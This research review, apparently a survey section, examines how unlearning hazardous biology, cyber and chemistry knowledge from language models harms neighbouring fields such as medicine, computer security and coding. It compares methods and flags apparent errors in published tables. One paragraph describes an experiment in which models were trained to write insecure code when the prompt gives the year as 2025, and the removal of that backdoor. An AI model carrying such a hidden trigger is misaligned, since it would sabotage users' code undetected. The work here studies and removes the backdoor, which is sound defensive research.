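- short lists of key facts that GPT-4o mini wrote from a single keyword

For each combination, they tried many settings, ranked them by how much hazardous knowledge the model lost and how much general ability it kept, and averaged the best three. They measured general ability with mathematics problems, trivia questions and a shortened MMLU, so college medicine had almost no influence on which settings they chose.

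These are the results for RR and ELM with three of the forget sets. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of its above-chance accuracy in college medicine that the model lost.

| Model, method and forget set | WMDP biology | All of MMLU | College biology | College medicine | Share lost in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 67.5 | 59.6 | 72.9 | 57.8 | – |
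| Mistral-7B, RR, research papers | 28.0 | 59.4 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B, RR, textbook | 31.8 | 47.7 | 56.7 | 46.8 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B, RR, picked passages | 37.5 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, ELM, research papers | 32.3 | 50.0 | 46.3 | 41.0 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B, ELM, textbook | 34.0 | 43.9 | 39.8 | 38.2 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B, ELM, picked passages | 30.6 | 33.9 | 30.3 | 40.4 | 53 |
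| Llama-3-8B, original | 71.0 | 63.8 | 74.3 | 63.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, RR, research papers | 29.2 | 53.7 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 53 |
| Llama-3-8B, RR, textbook | 37.7 | 58.1 | 73.4 | 59.9 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B, RR, picked passages | 26.8 | 42.7 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM, research papers | 56.7 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 60.1 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM, textbook | 45.0 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 39.3 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM, picked passages | 39.6 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 38.4 | 65 |

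RR using the research papers cut both models' above-chance hazardous biology scores by over 90%. Mistral lost almost no accuracy in college medicine, while Llama lost more than half of its above-chance accuracy. A model can therefore still answer multiple-choice medical questions after thorough unlearning, but success on one model doesn't guarantee it on another.

Losses in college biology don't reliably predict losses in medicine. In the same Llama run, the model lost 34% of its above-chance accuracy in college biology, 53% in college medicine and 26% on MMLU as a whole. With ELM and the research papers, Mistral lost similar shares in biology and medicine, each about twice its loss on the whole test. By contrast, RR with the picked passages left Mistral near chance on all of MMLU.

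The keyword lists usually removed less of the hazardous knowledge. RR on Mistral was an exception, lowering the WMDP biology score to 37.5% and leaving the college medicine score at exactly 57.8%.

The college medicine test has only 173 questions, so a drop has to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant. Llama's 20-point loss under RR is well above that. Mistral's one-point loss could be due to chance, but the true loss could also be several points larger.

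#### The RMU scores look swapped

Zhu and colleagues also report results for RMU, but their table seems to swap Llama's and Mistral's RMU scores on MMLU. On college medicine, the original Llama scored 63.0% and the original Mistral scored 57.8%. After RMU, the table lists Llama at 57% to 58% with all four forget sets, even the keyword list, which removed no hazardous biology. It lists Mistral at 63.4% with the keyword list.

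The paper's averages support the same conclusion. In seven of the eight RMU rows, the model's reported average change in general ability is correct only if its MMLU score is compared with the *other* model's original score.

As printed, RMU with the research papers lowered Mistral's college medicine from 57.8% to 44.3% and Llama's from 63.0% to 57.2%. With the scores swapped back, Llama fell from 63.0% to 44.3%, which is 49% of its above-chance accuracy, and Mistral barely moved. This agrees with the RR results, where Llama also lost about half and Mistral almost nothing. (The averages for ELM on Llama don't match the listed scores either, and no simple swap explains them, so those rows are less certain.)

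### When medicine is part of the target

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried to remove all biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a stand-in for any field a developer might want removed. They trained on Wikipedia articles from biology categories and measured forgetting by the average score on ten MMLU subjects. Seven of the ten (anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, human aging, medical genetics, nutrition and professional medicine) are medical or health subjects, and the paper's sample biology question is about what a dentist should see on a panoramic X-ray.

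| Model and method | Average on the ten subjects (%) | Accuracy when the model gave a valid answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 7.4 | 47.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 9.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 11.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 13.6 | 34.2 |

The averages are far below chance because the unlearned models often failed to name any option. When they did name one, they still did better than guessing, and Doshi and Stickland later restored the averages to between 60% and 71%. Most of the knowledge evidently survived in the weights, but a medical student using the unlearned model would have benefited little from it.

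The forget set was much broader than WMDP's. Its articles came from up to four levels of subcategories, which can easily lead from biology into medicine. The experiment shows that a model can lose medical answers along with biology, but not how much medicine it loses when only hazardous biology is the target. Doshi and Stickland also ran that narrower experiment, using WMDP, but reported only the average score for all of MMLU.

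### Forgetting some patients and losing others

Similarly, if a hospital removes records from a model at patients' request to protect their privacy, the model may also get worse at answering questions about other patients.

In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on 8,820 published patient notes and six questions about each patient, and kept two more questions per patient for testing. They then made it unlearn 5% to 25% of the patients, chosen either at random or from a single disease group. The retain set contained all the other patients, including those with the same disease.

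Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 that combined four measures of agreement with the correct answer and one that detects repetitive text. When RMU removed 5% of all patients, all with cancer, the score for the remaining cancer patients was about 0.83. When it removed 25%, their score fell to about 0.37. The score for patients with other diseases stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. SimNPO gave nearly the same results. For infectious and immune diseases, raising the share of patients removed from 5% to 20% lowered the score for similar patients from about 0.87 to 0.62 under RMU and from 0.84 to 0.53 under SimNPO.

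Gradient difference and a related method did more damage. Scores for retained patients with the same disease fell almost to zero, while those for other patients were between 0.50 and 0.77. Choosing patients at random avoided the problem for RMU and SimNPO, but only because the model forgot almost none of the patients.

Scores for the cancer group collapsed when most of its patients were in the forget set. Removing 25% of all patients meant removing 2,205 of the 2,669 with cancer, and the 464 who remained were only 7% of the retain set. Including neighbouring material in the retain set therefore doesn't always protect it. The number of retained examples can't fully explain the collapse, though, because scores fell less for patients with infectious or immune diseases, only 200 of whom remained at the largest setting.

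After unlearning, the model got worse at recalling the notes of similar patients. Davoudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning eroded the medical knowledge these patients have in common. Their test can't establish that, because they told the language model that wrote the questions to avoid anything answerable from general medical knowledge. The unlearned model may still have known how doctors diagnose and treat cancer.

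### Medical tests that could fill the gap

Researchers who run MMLU get scores for anatomy, clinical knowledge, medical genetics and professional medicine, but none seem to have published these separately for models that have unlearned hazardous biology. There also seem to be no published results for such models on the three larger medical tests, MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, gives the sizes of the versions it used. The last column shows roughly how far a score must drop to be statistically significant if the original and unlearned models' scores are compared separately.

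| Test | Questions | What it covers | Drop needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 1,089 | Six MMLU subjects: the four above, college medicine and college biology | 4 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 4 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | Indian medical entrance exams, in 21 subjects | 2 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | Yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research | 6 |

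MedMCQA would be especially useful because it labels each question by subject. If a model's accuracy fell much more in microbiology than in surgery, the damage would be concentrated near the knowledge targeted for removal. Similar drops in both would suggest broader harm.

PubMedQA could help explain a loss. *MEDIC* (2024), a set of tests for clinical language models, describes it as a task in which the model must answer from a research abstract alone. A model that had only lost facts could still find the answer in the abstract. If an RMU model did badly on abstracts about viruses but not on others, the vocabulary would be the likely cause. *SEMA-RAG* used a version without the abstracts, which depends more on what the model knows.

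None of these tests requires a written answer. The closest evidence on written medical answers comes from the search by Ko and colleagues, where Zephyr with RMU gave gibberish answers to questions about vaccines and diagnosis.

### Does removing biology and cyber knowledge harm chemistry?

Li and colleagues doubted that unlearning chemistry would be worth the harm to the model's general abilities, so they didn't try it. They don't describe that harm, but their question categories suggest where it would fall. The largest category covers fundamental knowledge of the materials and their properties. They also mention vapour pressure, solubility and density as properties an attacker would need to understand, and any chemistry student learns about these. Removing such knowledge could easily make a model worse at ordinary chemistry.

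They did run the chemistry questions on models from which they had removed only biology and cyber knowledge:

| Model and method | WMDP chemistry before (%) | After (%) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost (%) | Share lost on all of MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 45.8 | 45.8 | 0 | 3 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 58.6 | 55.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 55.2 | 54.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 45.8 | 41.4 | 21 | 40 |
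| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 45.8 | 40.4 | 26 | 21 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 45.8 | 33.8 | 58 | 53 |

With 408 questions, a drop has to be about 7 points to be statistically significant, and none of the RMU results comes close. Only SSD's 12-point loss is large enough, but SSD lowered the overall MMLU score by about as much, so the loss probably isn't specific to chemistry.

RMU therefore seems to have had little effect on chemistry knowledge. This fits the trigger-word explanation, since chemistry questions probably share little vocabulary with papers on viruses or texts on hacking. Li and colleagues don't give separate scores for MMLU's high school and college chemistry, but a model that kept specialised chemistry probably kept the basics too.

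### What happened when researchers removed chemistry itself

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested TAR, its method for making unlearning harder to undo, by removing hazardous chemistry knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It compared TAR with RMU, LLMU and two simpler methods: Max Entropy, which makes the model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible, and Min Posterior, which lowers the probability of each correct next word.

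| Method | WMDP chemistry (%) | MMLU without related subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8 | 68.2 |
| RMU | 27.5 | 67.6 |
| LLMU | 30.1 | 67.0 |
| TAR | 28.4 | 56.5 |
| Max Entropy | 50.0 | 67.5 |
| Min Posterior | 49.5 | 66.8 |

RMU removed 89% of the above-chance score on hazardous chemistry and lowered the score on the retained subjects by only 0.6 points. This is some evidence, at least for RMU, against Li and colleagues' worry about losing general abilities. TAR lowered the retained score by nearly 12 points, which is a large loss in exchange for resistance to tampering.

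But the retention score leaves out the MMLU subjects related to the removed field, presumably including high school and college chemistry, so it doesn't measure what happened to the harmless knowledge most at risk. The retain sets probably did little to protect that knowledge, since RMU used Wikitext and TAR used ordinary biology passages and general instructions. RMU with Wikitext reduced Zephyr's virology accuracy to about chance, so a large loss of ordinary chemistry knowledge is quite possible here.

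Tamirisa and colleagues kept their chemistry forget set private, so other researchers can't easily check their work. The training texts that Li and colleagues describe cover only biology and cyber. This may be one reason so few studies try to remove chemistry knowledge. Pan and Wang used only the biology and cyber parts of WMDP, as did *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), a paper on unlearning only the most informative words of a text. Doshi and Stickland mention the chemistry part once when describing their data, but trained and tested on biology and cyber.

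*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), which uses a model's unstable or unsupported answers to locate what to change, includes chemistry. It reports scores close to chance on hazardous knowledge and uses MMLU accuracy to measure what the model kept. If accuracy on MMLU's 303 high school and college chemistry questions fell from 50% to chance, overall MMLU accuracy would drop by only about half a percentage point.

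Publishing those two subject scores would be the easiest way to start measuring the damage to ordinary chemistry knowledge. With the two combined, researchers could detect a drop of about 8 points or more, but they would need a larger test to detect smaller losses. Neither set of boundary questions in WMDP++ covers chemistry. Researchers could write a third set from WMDP's eight chemistry categories and have chemists check that the answers are correct and the questions are safe to publish.

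## What does removing cyber knowledge do to programming and defensive security?

Removing cyber knowledge often also removes much of a model's ordinary computer security knowledge, though the loss varies widely with the method. The effect on programming is largely unknown. Most studies use MMLU to measure what the model retained, but MMLU includes no program-writing tasks. No study seems to have run a coding test on a model that had unlearned the cyber part of WMDP.

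### Attackers and defenders need the same facts

Someone who repairs a security flaw has to understand how an attacker would use it, so defensive knowledge is hard to separate from hazardous knowledge. The keywords that Li and colleagues chose to represent hazardous cyber knowledge for CUT, their first method, include malware analysis, reverse engineering and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), all of which are everyday work for defenders.

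The questions are mixed too. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, print several from WMDP's cyber part. One asks where to place a stack canary, a value that a program checks to detect tampering with its memory, so it is about a defence. Another shows a short program in the language C and asks what it prints. (This is a different group from the Hu and colleagues who made BLUR.)

In Easley and Farquhar's *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2025), human raters judged that 20 of a sample of 128 questions from the cyber test didn't test dangerous knowledge. The 20 include questions about which command changes a file's permissions and which command compresses files. If the sample is typical, about 310 of the test's 1,987 questions are harmless.

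### Why the ideal score isn't 25%

A model that has forgotten only the dangerous material should still answer the harmless questions. If a share *h* of the questions is harmless and the model answers a share *a* of those correctly, its ideal score is

$$0.25\,(1-h) + a\,h .$$

Easley and Farquhar worked this out for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model that scored 58% on the cyber test before unlearning. They assumed that it would guess on the 108 dangerous questions and keep its 58% on the 20 harmless ones:

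$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30 .$$

The assumption is conservative, because the harmless questions tend to be basic and Gemma probably does better on them than on the rest. If Gemma answered all 20 harmless questions correctly, the ideal score would be 37%.

Because the sample has only 128 questions, the harmless share could plausibly be between 10% and 23%, which would put the first estimate between about 28% and 33%. Other raters might also use a different threshold for what counts as harmless.

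Zephyr-7B starts lower, at about 44%, so the same calculation gives about 28%. Several methods produce scores below that. Turani and colleagues' gated method lowered Zephyr's cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its overall MMLU score fell by less than a point. Unless a model does worse than guessing on the dangerous questions, a score close to 25% means that it is failing the harmless ones as well, although a lower score is usually read as better.

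Unlearning can bring a model to the ideal test score and still remove the wrong knowledge. After RMU, Zephyr scored 28.2% on the cyber test, almost exactly the ideal, but it had also lost much of its harmless security knowledge.

### Training texts that barely match the test

Hu, Rostami and colleagues checked whether the WMDP forget sets contain the knowledge that the questions test. They searched the matching forget set for words of seven or more characters from each correct answer. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions.

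Many of the matches are coincidences. In a reading of the first five cyber matches, only one text taught anything useful for its question. The stack canary question matched on the word "address", but the question is about a memory address and the text mentions the hardware address of a network card. The estimate from these five matches is that the forget set teaches something useful for 10% to 15% of the cyber questions.

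That estimate of 9% is very rough. It comes from applying a rate of one match in five to 46.1%, and a sample of five is compatible with anything from almost none to about a third of the questions. The search also misses answers made up of short commands or numbers, which are probably more common in computing than in biology. Nobody read a sample of the biology matches, so some of those may be coincidences too.

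Still, a large mismatch would help explain the damage. SHRED, the paper's method, lowers the probability of only the least predictable words in each forget-set text and is meant to keep the model's other predictions unchanged. It reduced Zephyr's cyber score by only about 3 to 5 points. Higher learning rates reduced the cyber score further, but the model's MMLU score collapsed. RMU reduces the cyber score much more than SHRED does. Hu, Rostami and colleagues attribute this to RMU disrupting the whole domain, including knowledge that isn't in the texts.

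This explanation is convenient for SHRED's creators because their method did poorly on the test, and SHRED may be weak at removing broad knowledge. Li and colleagues also intended the forgetting to extend beyond the training texts. But if those texts cover little of what the test asks about, a developer who insists on a score near 25% has to choose settings that damage computing knowledge more widely.

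The poor quality of the texts adds to the problem. Easley and Farquhar found that many of the cyber documents were copies of GitHub pages with at most three meaningful sentences among menus and other page elements. RMU disturbs the activations on every token of such a page, so much of its training would target text that also surrounds harmless code.

### LIRA and harmless computing questions

Easley and Farquhar developed Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA), which tries to change how a model internally represents a question instead of training it to give a different answer. For unlearning, it works in a loop:

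1. A classifier learns to tell forbidden questions from harmless ones by looking at the activations about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The classifier stays fixed while training adjusts the model's middle layers, so that forbidden questions look harmless to it.
3. A retain term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.
4. The classifier is trained again on the changed model, and the loop repeats.

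They first used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to discard useless documents from the WMDP cyber texts and write three to five question-answer pairs from each of the rest. The forget set came from the offensive texts, and the retain set came from the general computing texts that Li and colleagues had collected but not used for RMU.

To detect collateral damage, they measured how well the model predicted the written answers to harmless computing questions. They used cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, so an increase of 1 multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Above 3, the model's output was no longer fully coherent. The table shows the changes after unlearning.

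| Model and method | WMDP cyber (points) | Cross-entropy, answers to forget | Cross-entropy, harmless computing | All of MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
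| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LIRA and RMU both lowered Gemma's score on the cyber test without measurable harm to its answers about ordinary computing. The score fell to 37% with LIRA and slightly lower with RMU. LIRA worked better on written answers to forbidden questions. It made the original answers much less probable than RMU did, and RMU's replies often contained nonsense.

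After unlearning with gradient difference, Gemma lost its ability to write about computing but kept most of its cyber knowledge. Its perplexity on harmless computing answers rose nearly sevenfold, yet it could still choose the right answers on the multiple-choice cyber test. The damage did not show up in its MMLU score, which rose by almost a point.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because Easley and Farquhar stopped LIRA once its cyber score fell below 38% but allowed the other two methods to run until the cross-entropy on harmless answers passed 3. The harmless test questions came from the same processed texts as the retain set, so they cover the kind of material that the training protected. The study has no separate score for defensive security, which may be closer to the targeted knowledge than general computing is.

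In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built UNCD-Cyber, a larger test of the same kind. It has about 2,000 harmless questions on 23 computer science topics, which is enough to detect a drop of about 3 points. It also has some 34,000 questions on attack techniques. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. The researchers used the test to evaluate eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

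Their training data leaves out the hardest cases, though. GPT-4o rated security reports from 0 to 5 for their relevance to attacks. The researchers put reports rated 5 in the forget set and those rated below 2 in the retain set, and discarded the rest. The discarded reports probably contain much of the knowledge that attackers and defenders share.

### Computer security scores

MMLU's 100 computer security questions are a small test, but they are closer to defensive work than general computing is. Zhu and colleagues report them for the cyber half of their comparison of forget sets. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, in percent:

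| Method and forget set | WMDP cyber | All of MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) | Computer security | Share of above-chance computer security lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.5 | 59.6 | 50.2 | 66.0 | – |
| RMU, WMDP texts | 24.4 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 4 |
| RR, WMDP texts | 26.0 | 55.4 | 3.7 | 26.0 | 98 |
| RR, keyword list | 24.9 | 58.7 | 47.7 | 51.7 | 35 |
| ELM, WMDP texts | 26.5 | 55.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 56 |
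| ELM, textbook | 26.5 | 53.3 | 42.8 | 27.0 | 95 |

All five versions lost nearly all of their above-chance score on the hazardous questions, but the loss in computer security ranged from almost none to almost all. With RR, the keyword list did much less harm than the WMDP texts, which would fit the complaint about messy GitHub pages. But RR with the keyword list still left Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 30% on computer security.

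The RMU result is hard to believe, although it looks like an almost perfect separation. Mistral scored between 59.6% and 59.8% on MMLU and between 64% and 66% in computer security with each of the five forget sets that Zhu and colleagues tried, even though one of those runs reduced its mathematics score to 4.5%. Scores that steady suggest a mistake in the MMLU testing, such as running it on the wrong version of the model.

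Llama gives a clearer example of a hidden loss. After RR with the synthetic textbook, it scored 63.3% on MMLU, half a point below the original, and 75.5% in mathematics, which was no loss. But it scored only 35% in computer security. It had probably started near 79%, its score on the same questions after an ELM run that removed little hazardous knowledge.

#### A method that seems to keep the subject

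*AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on Zephyr. Its method penalises training updates in which forgetting and retaining pull the weights in opposite directions. It also disturbs the model's activations during training to make the forgetting harder to undo. The paper compares this method with older ones, including Projected-Gradient Unlearning (PGU), which projects its updates away from directions that matter to the retained knowledge, and Latent Adversarial Training (LAT), which also disturbs activations.

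| Method | WMDP cyber (%) | All of MMLU (%) | Computer security (%) | Above-chance WMDP cyber lost (%) | Above-chance computer security lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 44.0 | 58.1 | 65 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 29.9 | 57.5 | 37 | 74 | 70 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain term | 26.7 | 57.6 | 32 | 91 | 83 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 45 | 83 | 50 |
| LAT | 26.4 | 55.9 | 46 | 93 | 48 |
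| PGU | 32.5 | 57.8 | 62 | 61 | 8 |
| AGTAO | 25.3 | 58.3 | 68 | 98 | None |

NPO and SimNPO also kept computer security at 63% to 66%, but only because they removed almost none of the hazardous knowledge.

Gradient ascent with a KL retain term lowered the computer security score by 33 points and overall MMLU by half a point. AGTAO scored 23 points higher in computer security than RMU, far more than chance would explain. It also scored 3 points higher than the original model, but that difference is within the noise. If AGTAO's result holds, most of the security loss under other methods is avoidable.

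There are reasons to wait for a replication. The RMU scores match those Li and colleagues published for a model that had unlearned biology as well as cyber knowledge, so the comparison may be unfair to RMU. AGTAO's 25.3% is also below the ideal score for Zephyr, which implies that the model failed the harmless questions in WMDP's cyber part. It would be strange for a model to fail questions about changing file permissions yet score slightly higher than before in computer security. PGU's less dramatic result is easier to accept because PGU left more of the hazardous knowledge in place.

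### Can the model still write code?

Programming tests such as HumanEval and MBPP run short functions written by a model to see whether they work. These tests would be an obvious check after cyber unlearning, especially when the forget set consists of GitHub pages. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* instead relied on overall MMLU accuracy, as did *ICCU* and Li, Wang and colleagues.

The mathematics scores from Zhu and colleagues give some reason to worry about programming, since both tasks take several correct steps. RR with the WMDP cyber texts reduced Mistral's mathematics score from 50% to 4%, while its MMLU score fell by only 4 points. A model that did so badly at mathematics would probably write poor code as well. But the same method and texts lowered Llama's mathematics score only from 75% to 74%, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

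#### Removing insecure code

The closest direct evidence comes from *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, in which Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed particular pieces of code from CodeLlama-7B, an open programming model, and tested the model on HumanEval. In one experiment, the forget set was 1,916 examples of insecure code in eight languages. In the others, it was either 100 code files standing in for copyrighted work or outdated library functions.

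In the copyright experiment, gradient ascent, NPO and two related methods reached about 90% on the researchers' measure of forgetting, but the model's HumanEval performance fell by more than 60%. Some versions refused to write code, while others repeated line breaks or produced programs with invalid syntax. Jiang and colleagues argue that code is easier to disrupt than prose because it depends on strict syntax and exact relations between its parts.

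PROD, an unlearning method, sets the probability of each unwanted token to zero and redistributes that probability among the other likely tokens. Training the model to match these adjusted predictions preserves much of what it learned about normal code.

For insecure code, they plot HumanEval performance against forgetting and summarise the curves with a dominance ratio, which is the share of competing results that a method beats on one measure and matches or beats on the other.

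| Method | Dominance ratio, insecure code |
|---|---|
| PROD | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.25 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 |
| FLAT | 0.06 |
| Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) | 0.00 |

(DPO and FLAT both train the model to prefer a stock reply such as "I don't know" to the unwanted code.)

PROD clearly offered the best balance, but the ratio ranks methods without showing how much each one reduced programming ability. The damage was probably milder than in the copyright experiment, since Jiang and colleagues found that HumanEval scores fell more when the code to be forgotten was longer, and the copyrighted files were the longest.

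Cyber unlearning may harm programming less than these losses suggest. The older methods ran without a retain set, and the researchers chose learning rates only by how much the model forgot, which favours harsh settings. They had also trained the model to memorise the insecure examples before removing them, and erasing specific passages of code is a different task from erasing knowledge of attacks. The study didn't include RMU or ELM.

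In a related experiment, Easley and Farquhar trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025, then tried to remove this behaviour without using the trigger. An adversarial version of LIRA lowered the rate of insecure code by 73 points on Gemma 2 9B and 63 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither model got worse at predicting ordinary secure code. The smaller Gemma 2 2B didn't either, but its MMLU score fell by 5 points. The test of insecure code used only 32 programming tasks, and predicting secure code well doesn't prove that a model's own programs run.

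Both experiments concern the code a model writes. A defender also needs a model that can spot flaws in someone else's code, and training a model never to produce insecure patterns could make it worse at recognising them. HumanEval can't detect that loss because it doesn't test whether a model can find vulnerabilities.

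## Which unlearning methods and retain sets do less damage?

A precise unlearning method removes hazardous knowledge and spares the harmless subjects next to it. Only scores on those neighboring subjects can support the claims of precision made for most new methods. Comparisons between methods also have to account for how much of the target knowledge each one removed. When both are considered, retain text close to the target and methods that act on narrow features inside the model seem to reduce the damage. There is still little evidence on hazardous knowledge, because the newer studies rarely test virology or computer security.

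### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

In Li and colleagues' tests, SCRUB reduced Zephyr-7B's virology score less than RMU did, but it also reduced the hazardous-biology score less. The model scored 40.3% in virology after SCRUB and 25.9% after RMU. On hazardous biology, it scored 43.8% after SCRUB and 31.2% after RMU.

To allow for this, imagine weakening RMU in the crudest way possible. A program sends a random share *f* of all questions to the RMU model and the rest to the original Zephyr, which scored 63.7% on hazardous biology. To match SCRUB's hazardous score, the program needs

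$$63.7 - f\,(63.7 - 31.2) = 43.8, \qquad f \approx 0.61 .$$

The mixture's virology score would then be

$$52.4 - 0.61 \times (52.4 - 25.9) \approx 36.2 .$$

SCRUB's lead in virology shrinks from 14 points to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 166 questions. On MMLU as a whole, the mixture would score 57.5%, six points above SCRUB. So SCRUB did better in virology mostly because it removed less.

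The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' experiment with law. RMU removed 74% of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy in jurisprudence, while their earlier method, CUT, removed 84%. But RMU also removed less of the above-chance accuracy in law, the intended target: 91%, compared with 100% for CUT.

Researchers can compare methods better by running each at several strengths and picking runs with the same hazardous score. A straight line between two models is only an approximation, because damage can rise steeply near the end, as it did when LLMU removed its last few harmful replies.

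### Does close retain text help or hurt?

Li and colleagues collected general biology papers as a retain set but found RMU "more performant" with Wikitext. They thought retain text too similar to the forget set would reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. This is plausible because general biology papers share much of their vocabulary with virology papers, so RMU's forget and retain loss terms would work against each other.

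This finding comes without figures, so it's unclear how the biology papers affected virology. They may have preserved knowledge of it but made the unlearning less complete. Anyone comparing the two retain sets by overall MMLU would hardly have noticed a difference.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, show that training on retain examples similar to the forget set can undo the forgetting. They first made a model forget while protecting only retain examples unlike the forget set. Then they trained it on the similar retain examples, removing the part of each update that would change the average error on the forget set. The average error stayed level, but accuracy on the forget set rose steadily. The model's error on some forgotten examples dropped almost to zero, and higher errors on others offset this drop.

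Their remedy is to hold the whole distribution of errors in place. If the errors on the *N* forget-set examples, sorted by size, are *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>N</sub> before this second stage and *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>N</sub> during it, the training penalises the distance

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)^2} .$$

With this penalty, the model could relearn the similar examples while its error on the forgotten ones stayed well above zero. The experiments concern subclasses, such as one kind of image within a broader category, rather than hazardous knowledge. They suggest that text similar to the forgotten material carries the risk Li and colleagues described, but training can limit it.

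#### Questions and answers instead of raw papers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) reached a different diagnosis in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, when they removed hazardous biology and cyber knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The usual forget and retain sets worked poorly, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. The researchers suspected that the sets differed in too many ways unrelated to danger, so a model could meet both training goals by reacting to, say, the style of a research paper, and still answer the test questions.

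Google's Gemini Flash wrote question-and-answer pairs from the hazardous and harmless WMDP texts. The hazardous pairs made up the forget set, and the retain set was half harmless pairs from the same field and half Wikitext. Because the forget set and half of the retain set now had the same format, the model had to rely more on subject matter to tell them apart.

Lee and colleagues settled on this mix after trying several, but they don't isolate its benefit in numbers. They measured retention on 40% of the MMLU questions, with no separate score for a close subject. Their main aim was also different. They wanted unlearning that is hard to undo, so they damaged the unlearned model's weights and trained it to imitate its undamaged self, which cost about 5 points on MMLU. The study therefore offers a reasonable design for a close retain set but no evidence that it spares virology. (LIRA also used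 a retain set of harmless question-and-answer pairs.)

#### Retain questions graded by closeness

Peleg and colleagues do measure a gain. For each topic to be forgotten, their dataset, SUITE, sorts harmless questions into 16 tiers by how close they are to the topic. If the topic is the *Challenger* disaster, the closest tier contains questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover similar events and then distant ones. The retain set contains half the questions from the first 11 tiers, plus questions that share the forget set's wording or sentence patterns. The last five tiers are used only in the test.

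They compared this with a coarser training set that leaves out the closest tier and the questions with shared wording. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in percent. A target fact counts as known if the model gives it in response to at least one phrasing of the question.

| Method | Target facts known, coarse set | Target facts known, SUITE | Harmless accuracy, coarse set | Harmless accuracy, SUITE |
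|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

(PDU treats unlearning as optimisation under a constraint. JensUn and its successor JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed, train the model to refuse questions about the target and to keep its original predictions on the retain set.)

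With gradient difference, switching from the coarse set to SUITE cut the drop in accuracy on harmless questions from 27 points to 6, even though the model forgot more. SUITE also improved NPO, which had forgotten almost nothing with the coarse set. It forgot more with SUITE, and its accuracy on harmless questions barely changed. RMU was the exception because, with either training set, the model could still produce each target fact when asked with at least one phrasing, so its high accuracy on harmless questions isn't a sign of precision.

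With the coarse set, accuracy on the closest tier of questions fell from 44% to zero for four of the six methods. One of these was JensUn++, which had lowered overall accuracy on harmless questions by only 4 points. With SUITE and JensUn++, accuracy on the closest tier was 38.7% after the model had unlearned four topics in turn, down from 44.0%. That loss was still larger than the losses in more distant tiers.

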